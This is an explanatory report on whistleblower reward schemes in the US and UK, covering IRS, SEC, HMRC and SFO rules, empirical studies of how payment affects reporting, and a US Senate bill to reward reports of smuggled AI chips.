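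Birkenfeld had asked the Justice Department for immunity but had not received it. He pleaded guilty in 2008 to conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors said he had held back his own role in helping his biggest client, the property developer Igor Olenicoff, hide $200 million. In August 2009 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, even though the prosecutor told the court that the government would probably not have discovered the UBS scheme without him. He served about two and a half years. In September 2012, weeks after he left prison, the IRS awarded him $104 million, or 26 per cent of the roughly $400 million it counted as collected because of him.

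A 2006 law made this possible. It entitles whistleblowers to 15 to 30 per cent of what the IRS collects if more than $2 million is in dispute. The IRS can reduce the award of someone who planned and initiated the evasion, and must refuse to pay anyone convicted for that role. It evidently did not put Birkenfeld in that category. The SEC would have had to refuse him, because its statute bars awards to anyone with a criminal conviction related to the case. The False Claims Act also excludes people convicted over their part in the fraud.

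The case for paying participants is that they often know the most. Birkenfeld knew how UBS bankers hid the accounts because he had done it himself, while an honest colleague might only have suspected something. Solicitors Journal's *Paying for information* quotes Nicole Creola Kelly, then head of the SEC's whistleblower office, as saying in 2021, "We pay whistleblowers to have culpability." But someone could help build a scheme, profit from it for years and then collect an award for exposing it. The test of who planned and initiated the evasion reduces this danger without excluding every subordinate who took part, though it would still have allowed a payment to Birkenfeld, who earned his living from the evasion.

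Punishing Birkenfeld for his crime was consistent with paying him for his information, since an award is not immunity. But he was sentenced three years before he received the award. During that time, a banker in a similar position knew that the most prominent UBS whistleblower was going to prison or was already there, and had no idea that he would be paid $104 million. The case probably deterred some participants in wrongdoing from reporting before it encouraged any.

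The IRS has continued to pay large awards. In fiscal 2024 it paid whistleblowers about $123.5 million, based on roughly $475 million it had collected. Its larger awards often take around a decade, so Birkenfeld's five-year wait was relatively short.

### Britain's refusal in 2014

British law has mainly tried to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. In July 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, decided against also paying them. Several of the regulators' objections look weaker now, though others have held up.

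They feared malicious or speculative reports. The SEC's two prolific filers suggest that an open offer does attract many useless reports, but so does an ordinary hotline. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, received 170,992 reports in the year to March 2026 and paid informants a total of £1.388 million, according to its annual report. That is an average of about £8 per report, so few of those people can have expected a large payment. The SEC does not publish how many of its tips are malicious, so its record cannot show whether large awards make that problem worse.

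The regulators also worried about entrapment, in which someone encourages wrongdoing in order to report it. The SEC's four reductions in 2025 for involvement in the wrongdoing do not show whether anyone did this. Its eight reductions for delay are more troubling, because the harm and the eventual penalty may both grow while a whistleblower waits, although some of the eight may have waited out of fear. Cutting awards for delay is a sensible response, but it works only if whistleblowers know about the rule when they are deciding whether to wait.

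A defence lawyer can tell a court that a paid witness has a reason to lie. American experience only partly answers this objection. The SEC brings civil cases, which have a lower standard of proof than criminal cases, and documents can often make the whistleblower's testimony unnecessary. The SFO brings criminal cases and would have to tell the defence about any promised reward. It has struggled with such duties. BCL's *What Is To Come From The SFO In 2026?* (2026) notes that failures to disclose material had already caused a trial to collapse. Criminal courts do, however, hear evidence from accomplices who hope for shorter sentences, and a financial reward is not obviously more likely to corrupt a witness.

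Another objection was that rewards would raise expectations among people with weak information, and this has proved correct. In fiscal 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people and gave awards to 48. The regulators also argued that American incentives benefited only a small number of whistleblowers, which is still the case. Both points are good reasons not to treat awards as a replacement for protection, though they don't show that the programme fails to catch wrongdoers.

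The regulators also expected awards to undermine companies' internal reporting. In several past years, the SEC reported that at least three quarters of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns internally. That is reassuring, but the figure excludes people who went straight to the SEC and received nothing. The regulators complained that there was no empirical evidence for incentives, but economists have since published a good deal of it, mostly on American programmes.

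Finally, they thought that large payments would clash with British expectations about reporting wrongdoing. British whistleblowers seem less reluctant than this suggests. More than 700 UK nationals have reported to American authorities since 2012, according to Mayer Brown's *Eye On Economic Crime* (2026). The SFO's interim director, Graham McNulty, said in June 2026 that they were the second-largest group using American incentive programmes, as Mondaq's *SFO Sets Out Plans For More Proactive Enforcement* reports. In December 2024, when the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, published research favouring rewards, his predecessor, Nick Ephgrave, spoke of a "brain drain" of intelligence to the United States. He called the research an "unanswerable" case for reform, according to the law firm Ashurst.

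It is a good case, but 700 people since 2012 is only about 50 a year. The SFO handled 167 whistleblower disclosures in 2024–25 without paying for them, according to Solicitors Journal. Some of the 700 may have gone to American authorities because the wrongdoing concerned American markets, or because they thought those authorities were more likely to act.

### The British tax authority's scheme

HMRC had long paid informants small sums at its discretion. In 2024–25 it paid £852,438 in total, less than the year before, according to MoneyWeek's *HMRC rewarded tax informants with £850,000*. In November 2025 it added the Strengthened Reward Scheme for large cases and kept the older arrangement for smaller ones. The IRS's whistleblower office helped set up the new scheme, according to *IRS Says It Helped Set Up UK Whistleblower Reward Scheme* (2026).

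An informant can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest, if the information leads HMRC to collect at least £1.5 million. The smallest reward is therefore £225,000. Draft legislation in HMRC's *Deduction of income tax at source* (2026) would require HMRC to deduct income tax at the additional rate, currently 45 per cent, before paying the informant, which would reduce the smallest reward to £123,750.

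HMRC promises less than the American programmes do. *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion* describes HMRC's rewards as discretionary, even for someone who meets every condition. HMRC pays only once it has collected the tax and the taxpayer has no appeals left. It will not tell informants what percentage they received, because this could reveal a taxpayer's confidential affairs (HMRC, *Compliance Reform Forum Minutes of meeting held on 05 February 2026*, 2026). An informant who receives £300,000 therefore cannot check whether it was 15 per cent of £2 million or 20 per cent of £1.5 million.

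The exclusions are also broad. HMRC will not pay:

- anonymous informants, or people acting for someone else
- current or former civil servants and government contractors who learned the information in that work
- the taxpayer, or anyone who planned and started the evasion or avoidance
- people whose information HMRC may already have or could have found through routine checks
- people whom the law requires to disclose the information, or forbids to disclose it
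- people who got the information from someone ineligible

The fifth exclusion could defeat much of the scheme's purpose. HMRC hopes to hear from accountants and lawyers, and has made a webinar to help them understand the scheme, according to its *New support materials for Strengthened Reward Scheme for informants*. But the law often requires these professionals either to report suspected crime or to keep a client's affairs secret. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants raised the complexity of such duties with HMRC in February 2026. A banker in Birkenfeld's position might also be ineligible, since Swiss law forbids bank staff to reveal clients' accounts. The guidance does not specify whether a foreign secrecy law counts.

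It is too early to judge the new scheme's results. HMRC's total payments to informants rose by about 63 per cent in 2025–26, to £1.388 million, but the annual report gives no separate figure for the scheme. The scheme had existed for only about four months of that year and pays nothing until any appeals are over, so the rise almost certainly came from older cases. IFA Magazine's *New data shows 1,200 whistleblowers could be rewarded by HMRC* reports that the law firm Pinsent Masons found more than 1,200 HMRC investigations in a year that had collected enough tax to qualify. HMRC could pay that many people only if every case had an eligible informant.

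### What the Serious Fraud Office could pay for

The SFO cannot yet offer such rewards. Ephgrave left at the end of March 2026 without getting a scheme, but in July an independent review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher recommended one. On 12 October the government opened a consultation, *Whistleblowing* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), which runs until 8 January 2027. The government supports paying SFO whistleblowers in principle and is asking how to do it.

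Under the proposals, the information would have to be significant and original, and lead to a successful outcome against a company, such as a conviction or a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the company avoids trial by accepting conditions that usually include a financial penalty. Legal 500's *Long Anticipated Whistleblower Incentive Reforms Subject To Consultation* (2026) explains that the reward would be a percentage of the penalty, paid out of the penalty itself. The government has not proposed a percentage. It has also left open whether a court or the SFO should decide who gets paid, according to Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

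Fisher also recommended making it a crime to knowingly submit a false report under the scheme, or to harass or intimidate someone who uses it. The first offence would address the regulators' old fear of malicious reports, but it could also frighten an honest whistleblower who is unsure of the facts. The word "knowingly" ought to protect that person, though they might not realise this without legal advice.

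The proposal covers only economic crime. National Law Review's *Whistleblower bounties* supports this limit and warns that rewarding reports about matters without a direct cash value, such as health and safety, would "truly open the floodgates". The worry about volume is reasonable, but cash value is a poor guide to which cases deserve an investigator's time, because a fraud can be trivial and a safety failure can kill people. The same consultation includes a question on whether legal protection should cover more kinds of wrongdoing, given the emerging risks from AI. Britain is therefore considering protection for some AI whistleblowers and payment for fraud whistleblowers, under separate rules.

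### Paying by rule or paying for a disc

| | SEC | IRS | False Claims Act | HMRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest case | Sanctions above $1 million | Over $2 million in dispute | No minimum | £1.5 million of tax collected |
| Share | 10–30% of money collected | 15–30% of money collected | 15–25% if the government takes over, 25–30% if it declines | 15–30% of tax, without penalties or interest |
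| Treatment of participants | Can reduce the award; must refuse it after a related conviction | Can reduce the award of a planner; must refuse it if convicted for that role | Court can reduce a planner's share; no share after conviction over the fraud | No reward for anyone who planned and started it |
| Can the whistleblower challenge the amount? | Not if it is within the range | Yes, in the US Tax Court | Yes, in the courts | The guidance provides no way to do so |

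Unlike the people who sold bank data to Germany, whistleblowers under these programmes cannot bargain, and they get nothing if their information leads nowhere. But a successful award can cost the government much more than a disc. Birkenfeld's $104 million was worth about €80 million at the time, roughly four times the net price of North Rhine-Westphalia's eleven discs. The state paid about 1 per cent of what it gained, which the more cautious estimate puts at €1.7 billion, while the IRS paid Birkenfeld 26 per cent of the proceeds it counted. This comparison somewhat overstates the return on the discs, because the German total includes confessions by people who were not on them. Even so, a government that is confident about a disc would save money by buying it outright.

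The programmes also differ from a purchase in how they treat documents. A seller's disc is valuable because it holds many client files. HMRC, by contrast, tells informants not to investigate further or encourage anyone to commit a crime to get more information. Its online form does not accept attachments, though an informant can mention that documents exist. The SFO proposals would take account of whether a whistleblower obtained information dishonestly or illegally.

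American rules are more permissive towards whistleblowers. The SEC does not treat information as original if an American court finds that the whistleblower obtained it in breach of federal or state criminal law. As worded, this exclusion would not cover a theft that broke only Liechtenstein's law. The SEC also forbids employers from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff reporting to it, but this does not entitle an employee to copy everything on the company's server.

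Mary Cafasso, an employee of the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, copied almost eleven gigabytes of company files before suing on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the company's claim against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The judges saw some merit in protecting whistleblowers who take documents they reasonably need, but thought she had copied far too much and too indiscriminately. This limit is hard to apply because a whistleblower may have to decide which documents are relevant while under pressure and without a lawyer. But it does discourage the wholesale copying that made the German discs worth buying.

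## What studies find about how payment changes disclosure

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. They found that employees did so far more often where the law offered them money. British regulators overlooked at least this study when they complained in 2014 that there was no empirical evidence for whistleblower incentives. Later researchers have used court records, laboratory games and a field experiment to find out whether awards also distort what people report.

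### More reports and weaker reports

Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against American companies with assets of at least $750 million, and dropped cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which they regarded as probably frivolous. For each remaining case, they searched around 800 news articles to find out who had brought the scandal to light. Employees made 17 per cent of the detections, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

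In health care the government pays many of the bills, so employees can often earn awards under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there and 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained when the economists allowed for heavier regulation and flatter hierarchies. But employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole sample, of which the percentages imply about seven were in health care, so a few different cases could have changed the result considerably.

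In the same data, employees' share of detections fell from 18 to 13 per cent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for corporate whistleblowers without offering them money. This doesn't prove that protection failed, because auditors and the SEC became more active at the same time. That would have lowered employees' share even if employees had exposed just as many frauds as before.

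Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) had far more cases and a better comparison in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. Their data covered 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. In that period, three regional appeals courts each issued a ruling that raised what whistleblowers could expect to earn. One gave whistleblowers more freedom to negotiate settlements, another let them recover more than their first complaint had alleged, and the third allowed penalties far above the government's loss. Each ruling bound only the courts in its own region, so the economists could compare the change there with the change elsewhere.

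After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9 per cent more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average allegation. The share of cases it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 (apparently percentage points). Critics of awards would expect shorter investigations and lower shares, because officials should be able to dismiss a rush of baseless claims quickly.

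The evidence that lawsuits increased is convincing. It is less certain that their quality improved, because the rulings may also have changed how officials behaved. As Dey and colleagues point out, the ruling on settlements gave the department a reason to join more cases to stop deals at the government's expense. They checked whether cases the department had started on its own changed in the same way, and found smaller effects. But those cases involve no whistleblower with whom a defendant could make a deal, so the check cannot rule out this explanation.

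Most lawsuits were already weak, even if larger awards did not make the average one weaker. Fewer than 30 per cent ended in a settlement, which the economists take as a sign that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of cases were frivolous in health care than elsewhere, but they counted shareholders' lawsuits, and a baseless tip from an employee might never lead to one.

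Neither study reveals much about programmes that accept tips. Whistleblowers usually need a lawyer to sue under the False Claims Act, and a lawyer who works for a share of the proceeds has little reason to take a hopeless case. But anyone can send the SEC thousands of tips, as two people have done. Because of this difference, Casey and Niblett compare lawsuits with reports to an agency in *Noise Reduction*. They argue that a good system has to bring out useful information that would otherwise be lost among low-quality reports.

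Research by the accounting scholar Heemin Lee suggests that award laws can also help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*. If so, a successful programme might eventually receive fewer true reports because there would be less fraud to report, and a falling count would not necessarily mean it was failing.

### How large an award should be

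In a theoretical paper published in 2016 and excerpted earlier by the law blog barnoldlaw (2015), Yehonatan Givati asked when a government should reward whistleblowers instead of employing more police and investigators. The answer depends partly on how large an award it takes to make companies obey the law.

Suppose a company can gain $2 million by breaking a rule, but faces a $10 million penalty if an employee reports it. Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile once the chance of a report exceeds 20 per cent. Suppose also that the employee's personal cost of reporting is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million, and that the company does not know the amount. An award of $200,000 would persuade 20 per cent of employees to report, so the government has to offer slightly more than that to deter the company.

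If the company's gain is $4 million instead, the chance of a report has to exceed 40 per cent, and the award has to exceed $400,000. If the gain stays at $2 million but reporting costs employees up to $2 million, the award again has to exceed $400,000. The best award therefore rises with both the wrongdoer's gain and the whistleblower's cost.

False reports change the calculation if some of them succeed. Let p be the chance that a company pays the penalty after breaking the rule, f the chance that it pays because of a false report after obeying, F the penalty and G the gain from breaking the rule. Obeying is worthwhile only if

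(p − f) × F > G

With p at 30 per cent and no false reports, the left side is $3 million, so a company that could gain $2 million obeys. If f is 15 per cent, the left side falls to $1.5 million and the company breaks the rule, because obeying would still leave it at risk of the penalty. A larger award improves compliance only if it raises p by more than it raises f. A government that struggles to recognise false reports may do better to spend the money on investigators.

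Accounting scholars Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng have also argued that a very large award can reduce whistleblowing, according to McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. If officials expect such an award to attract speculative tips, they may become reluctant to investigate any tips, and employees with good information may then see less point in reporting.

Above a certain amount, a larger reward brings nobody else forward. In the example, everyone would report for $1 million. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), a business lobby's paper, suggests limiting each award to $15 million and estimates that this would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases of the previous 25 years. The estimate assumes that all those whistleblowers would still have sued, which is plausible for most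 people but less so for a highly paid executive who thinks the case has little chance of success.

How much whistleblowers lose by reporting is hard to measure. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 per cent of named employees said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had to accept significantly different responsibilities, but the sample was only 17 people. Dey and colleagues compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same companies. In later years the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, a loss of about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. But the study used the median income in each person's neighbourhood as the measure of their income, so a whistleblower who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would hardly have affected the result.

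Dey and colleagues compared these losses with an expected award of about $140,000. They multiplied an 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's 20 per cent share. At those odds, more than four in five whistleblowers would get nothing, and the others wait four years on average. Bankhead (2010) reported that many whistleblowers in health-care fraud cases felt the money did not match what they had sacrificed.

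### Collusion and hush money

An award also has to be smaller than the penalty, or a company and an employee could collude to stage a violation and split the profit. If the penalty is $10 million and the award is $12 million, they would gain $2 million between them. If the award is 30 per cent of the penalty, the employee would receive $3 million but the pair would lose $7 million overall.

That limit is not enough if the violation itself makes money. Suppose a company gains $4 million from a violation that carries a $5 million penalty. If a colluding employee collects a 30 per cent award of $1.5 million, together they end up $500,000 ahead. Collusion is unprofitable only if the company's gain plus the award is less than the penalty. The False Claims Act usually meets this condition, because the company owes three times the government's loss, while the overcharge plus even a 30 per cent award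 is less than twice the loss.

If the award is low, however, a company can pay an employee more to stay silent. A company certain to face a $10 million penalty if an employee reports it can offer that employee $5 million, which is more than a $3 million award and still saves the company $5 million. Any award below the penalty leaves room for such an offer, so the law has to forbid these payments.

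The 1994 appeals ruling prevented the Justice Department from vetoing a settlement in a case it had not joined. A defendant could then offer the whistleblower a larger settlement in return for a broad release from liability, even though the release could limit the government's own later claims. Dey and colleagues describe this incentive but do not count how many such deals were made.

### Delay and internal reporting

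A percentage award can give whistleblowers a reason to wait while the penalty grows. Suppose a report today would lead to a $5 million penalty, and a report next year to an $8 million penalty. At 20 per cent, waiting raises the award from $1 million to $1.6 million. But someone else may report first and leave the whistleblower with nothing. If the chance of that is above 37.5 per cent, waiting lowers the expected award.

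The False Claims Act encourages whistleblowers to file quickly because it bars a lawsuit that repeats an earlier one. The ruling that let them recover more than they first alleged may also have reduced the temptation to wait, because they could file early and increase the claim later.

There is little evidence on how long people wait for a larger award, beyond the few awards the SEC has reduced for delay. In the thirty cases that Beri and Baker studied, at least 67 per cent of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Most of them had no prospect of an award, so the figure is at best a baseline for comparison with people who did.

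The Institute for Legal Reform shares the British regulators' worry that awards undermine internal reporting, and proposes limiting the award to 10 per cent for anyone who doesn't report internally.

Dey and colleagues used court papers from 1,335 lawsuits by employees to test the concern that larger payments discourage internal reporting. Of the 1,666 employees involved, 897 said they had first raised the matter inside the company. When the appeals rulings made lawsuits more lucrative, the share of lawsuits that followed an internal report did not fall significantly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so any reduction was probably small.

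The employees who bypassed their companies did not bring weaker cases either. About 30 per cent of their lawsuits ended in a settlement, compared with about 25 per cent of lawsuits that followed an internal report. Employees who had reported to the company first said that it ignored 60 per cent of their allegations and investigated only 6 per cent. These figures leave out companies that fixed the problem, since their employees had less reason to sue.

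An important weakness of the test is that Dey and colleagues could not tell whether employees had given their companies enough time to respond before suing. Someone who told a manager on Monday and sued on Friday would count as having reported internally. Larger awards could therefore lead more employees to treat internal reporting as a formality without reducing the number who do it.

Other research also suggests that most whistleblowers raise the problem with their employer first. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2010) covers a small group of people who had sued under the False Claims Act. According to Dey and colleagues' summary, nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally, and few had originally intended to sue.

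The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 article on awards for reporting environmental violations. Leeb (2025), in *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to be Unsubstantiated*, says that Iwasaki statistically disproved the idea that awards discourage internal reporting. Leeb was an intern at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and she gives no sample size or effect size. She also cites a finding that 92 per cent of retaliation cases follow internal reports. This is weak evidence about the effect of awards, because an employer can hardly retaliate over a confidential report that it doesn't know about.

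### Large fines and copied files

Percentage awards pay best for violations with large fines, and these are not always the most harmful ones. At 20 per cent, an employee who exposes overbilling that leads to a $10 million penalty earns $2 million. An employee who exposes a dangerous safety failure with a maximum fine of $100,000 earns at most $20,000, or nothing if the programme has a minimum case size, as the SEC and IRS programmes do.

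The gap between health care and other industries fits this concern, since employees exposed more frauds where they could earn money. Among the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues collected, 56 per cent alleged fraud against the Department of Health and Human Services and 16 per cent against the Department of Defense. But the False Claims Act covers only fraud against the government, so those shares may reflect how much the two departments spend. To prove a distortion, researchers would need to show that payment drew attention away from more harmful violations.

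An insider who knows of only one violation cannot choose a more lucrative one. That choice is more likely to be made by whistleblowers' lawyers, who can turn down cases with small penalties, and by officials, who decide what to investigate. A regulator could reduce the bias toward lucrative cases by raising the penalties for harmful violations or by paying fixed amounts for reports about them.

An award that depends on proof may also encourage employees to copy every file they can. Fewer than 30 per cent of lawsuits end in a settlement, so employees may think more evidence is worth the risk of copying it. Mary Cafasso copied eleven gigabytes, which shows that excessive copying happens, but not how often or whether money causes it. An employee who fears retaliation might copy the same files in self-defence.

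The government can reduce whistleblowers' need to copy records if it has strong powers to obtain them itself. In False Claims Act cases, investigators can demand a company's records while the lawsuit is still secret, so a whistleblower who can tell them which records to ask for may not need to take any.

### When an award weakens the moral motive

Several experiments offer evidence on whether payment crowds out other motives for reporting. *The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) used experimental surveys to compare monetary rewards with protection, fines and a legal duty to report. Offering money sometimes led to less reporting, but respondents were only predicting their own behaviour, which is easier than actually reporting and risking a job.

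*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes another experiment in which people were sometimes less willing to report with an incentive than without one. One possible reason is that some programmes pay awards only for cases above a minimum size, a rule that ASIS's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) discusses in connection with crowding out. An employee who learns that a case is too small for an award may conclude that it is also too small to report.

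In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran a game for real money with 471 participants at a Californian university. Some played the managers and employees of small firms, and others played members of the public. A manager could double the firm's shared fund by "breaking the law", which took money from every member of the public. Before the game, each firm's members did team-building tasks so that employees would feel some loyalty.

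Each of the 206 employees had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, employees who reported also received a $5 award, for a net gain of $2.50. The economists also varied whether members of the public knew that the offence cost them money, and whether they could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

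| Setting | Employees willing to report without an award | With an award |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its losses, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its losses, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

The award raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four settings. Butler and colleagues found no sign that money weakened the effect of public approval, as they had thought it might. The award made no difference in the fourth setting, where the public knew about its losses but could not send messages. They suggest that money may have displaced a private moral motive there, though they had not designed the experiment to test this. The groups averaged only about 26 employees, so this exception needs replication before anyone relies on it.

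Most of the earlier experiments that Butler and colleagues review also support the use of awards. In one, even modest rewards made people more likely to report. In another, on tax evasion, money strongly increased reporting, with little sign that it crowded out other motives. These games help isolate a motive, but a student who gives up $2.50 faces a much smaller loss than someone who risks a career. The game that Butler and colleagues ran also gave participants no way to make false accusations, so it cannot show whether awards encourage them.

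The best evidence of crowding out comes from the Afghan Ministry of Education, where Fiorin (2023), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked 2,040 employees to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. He offered some of them money for reporting an absence. He also gave some employees examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face, and promised the rest that he would not forward their reports to the government.

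Offering money reduced the share of employees who reported an absence from 15 to 10 per cent when colleagues might face penalties, but raised it from 6 to 12 per cent when the reports had no consequences. The employees evidently had some interest in the money, but Fiorin concludes that many objected to earning it by harming someone else.

These results are compatible with the laboratory findings, because participants in the game reported a superior who had taken money from strangers, while the Afghan employees informed on their peers. Money probably backfires most when a whistleblower expects an ordinary colleague to suffer. A penalty on a large company may feel different, since its owners bear most of the cost, but an employee who expects friends to lose their jobs could still find an award distasteful.

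People can also act from moral motives when they stand to receive a very large award. The whistleblowers whom Kesselheim and colleagues studied could receive a share of the proceeds, but according to Beri and Baker's account of the study, their three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. People tend to describe their motives flatteringly, and the study could not include anyone whom the money had deterred from reporting. Still, it makes little sense to assume that someone who accepts an award acted only for money.

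### Whether a paid whistleblower is less believable

The studies offer only indirect evidence on whether payment makes a witness less credible. Dey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Call and co-authors, which found that companies faced higher penalties and guilty executives longer prison sentences when a whistleblower was involved. This suggests that courts do not generally distrust whistleblowers, although people may be more likely to report the worst offences, which would be punished severely anyway. The finding also does not show how courts treat a witness who expects to be paid.

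The increase in settlements after the appeals rulings is weak evidence that awards do not seriously damage whistleblowers' credibility with jurors. A defendant who expected a jury to disbelieve the whistleblower would have less reason to settle. However, the rulings also raised the amounts at stake, and no jury hears the testimony when a case settles. A better test would be to give mock jurors the same testimony with and without an award and compare their verdicts.

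### How well the evidence supports each distortion

Most of this evidence concerns fraud, not safety. A false invoice leaves behind a document and a sum of money, but a safety warning may depend on an expert's judgement about an accident that has not happened. The findings on lawsuit quality are therefore a poor guide to the quality of safety reports. The findings on crowding out may apply more widely, because people can dislike profiting from a colleague's punishment whatever the offence.

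| Distortion | Strength of support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Well supported in some settings | Money reduced reporting in a large field experiment, though awards increased it in most laboratory settings |
| More weak reports | Weakly supported | Two people send a large share of the SEC's tips, but larger incentives did not visibly weaken lawsuits |
| Attention to large fines over greater harm | Weakly supported | Percentage awards create the incentive, but the studies do not show that people neglected worse violations |
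| Delay | Weakly supported | The SEC has reduced awards for it, but the link with money is uncertain |
| Bypassing internal reporting | Weakly supported | The best study found no significant fall in internal reporting |
| Copying too many documents | Untested by these studies | A court case shows that it happens, but not that awards make it more common |
| Lower credibility as a witness | Untested by these studies | The evidence on penalties and settlements does not isolate the effect of payment |

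## The American bill to pay for reports of smuggled AI chips

Most of the whistleblowers in these studies reported fraud. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill that would also pay people who report illegal exports, particularly of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Its sponsors modelled it on the SEC's award programme. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

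### How restricted chips reach China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules, but neither BIS nor the exporters can fully track a chip once a foreign distributor resells it. In mid-2025, BIS had one officer to investigate violations and carry out inspections across Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare.

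Small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia often act as intermediaries. Three smuggling cases that came to light in 2024 involved nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $230 million. In early 2025 Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million to China.

Even a huge violation can go unnoticed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made millions of chips that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. This came out only after TechInsights, a research firm, examined a Huawei chip and recognised TSMC's work.

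Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations of export controls, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even a civil penalty without evidence that the company knew what it was doing. Shipping records may show where a server went, but an employee is more likely to have the messages in which managers discussed the real buyer.

### What the Senate passed

Under the Act, any individual, including a foreigner, can be a whistleblower, and several people can report together. Federal employees acting within their duties cannot claim an award, nor can anyone on the government's main sanctions and export blacklists. Companies cannot claim an award either, so TechInsights would have received nothing for its discovery, though its analysts might have qualified if they had reported it themselves. Despite its title, the Act covers every kind of violation of the main export control law.

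The whistleblower must provide original information before any official asks for it. If the information leads to a fine, the Commerce Department may pay 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The word "may" lets the department pay nothing, and the Act does not expressly allow an appeal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief*, written before the Senate vote, describes a minimum of $1 million in penalties, but the version that passed has no minimum.

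The department cannot pay for information that people obtained through certain compliance, audit and accounting jobs, or by breaking federal or state criminal law. It can make an exception if the whistleblower reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to stop serious financial harm or that the company was obstructing an investigation, or if at least 120 days have passed since the whistleblower reported the matter internally. As worded, these exceptions cover even stolen information, which IAPS thought might be too generous. For example, an employee could break into a manager's files, show them to a supervisor, wait 120 days and then claim an award.

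The Act also lacks the SEC's ban on paying people convicted of a related crime. Someone who helped smuggle the chips could therefore apply, although the department could refuse.

Whistleblowers can report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but may have to identify themselves to be paid. The bill bars employers from punishing them for lawfully reporting a violation, whether to the government or inside the company. A whistleblower who proves retaliation in federal court gets their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs.

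The department would have to open the programme and an online portal within 120 days of the Act becoming law. It would have 60 days to decide whether each report was credible and, if so, to start a formal investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that. The 90-day figure is in the text that passed, although the sponsors' announcement and a news report on the vote, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, both give 30 days. The updates could reveal very little, because the department may withhold even the existence of an investigation. The Act sets no deadline for paying an award, and SEC whistleblowers have often waited years for theirs.

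Awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would receive the fines from cases that depended on a whistleblower's information. Grunewald expected the programme to be funded initially by the penalties BIS already collects, typically about $13 million a year since 1996. The Senate's version does not allow this, because fines from other cases would not go into the fund. BIS would therefore have to cover the early costs from its existing budget, which was $191 million in 2025.

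Once the fund has paid all outstanding awards, BIS could spend the rest of that year's money on enforcing export controls generally. IAPS had advised against this because it would give the agency a reason to pursue fines for revenue.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Senate passed the Act by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and the House received it the next day (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June the companion bill's sponsor, Tom Kean, submitted a similar programme to the House Rules Committee as an amendment, apparently to the annual defence authorisation bill (House Rules Committee, 2026).

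Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century, so lawmakers often try to attach other measures to it. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include three chip measures. The measures would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, require exporters to monitor where chips go, and limit sales of chipmaking equipment. The whistleblower programme was not among them. American Compass and other conservative groups asked for the same three measures in a letter to House leaders.

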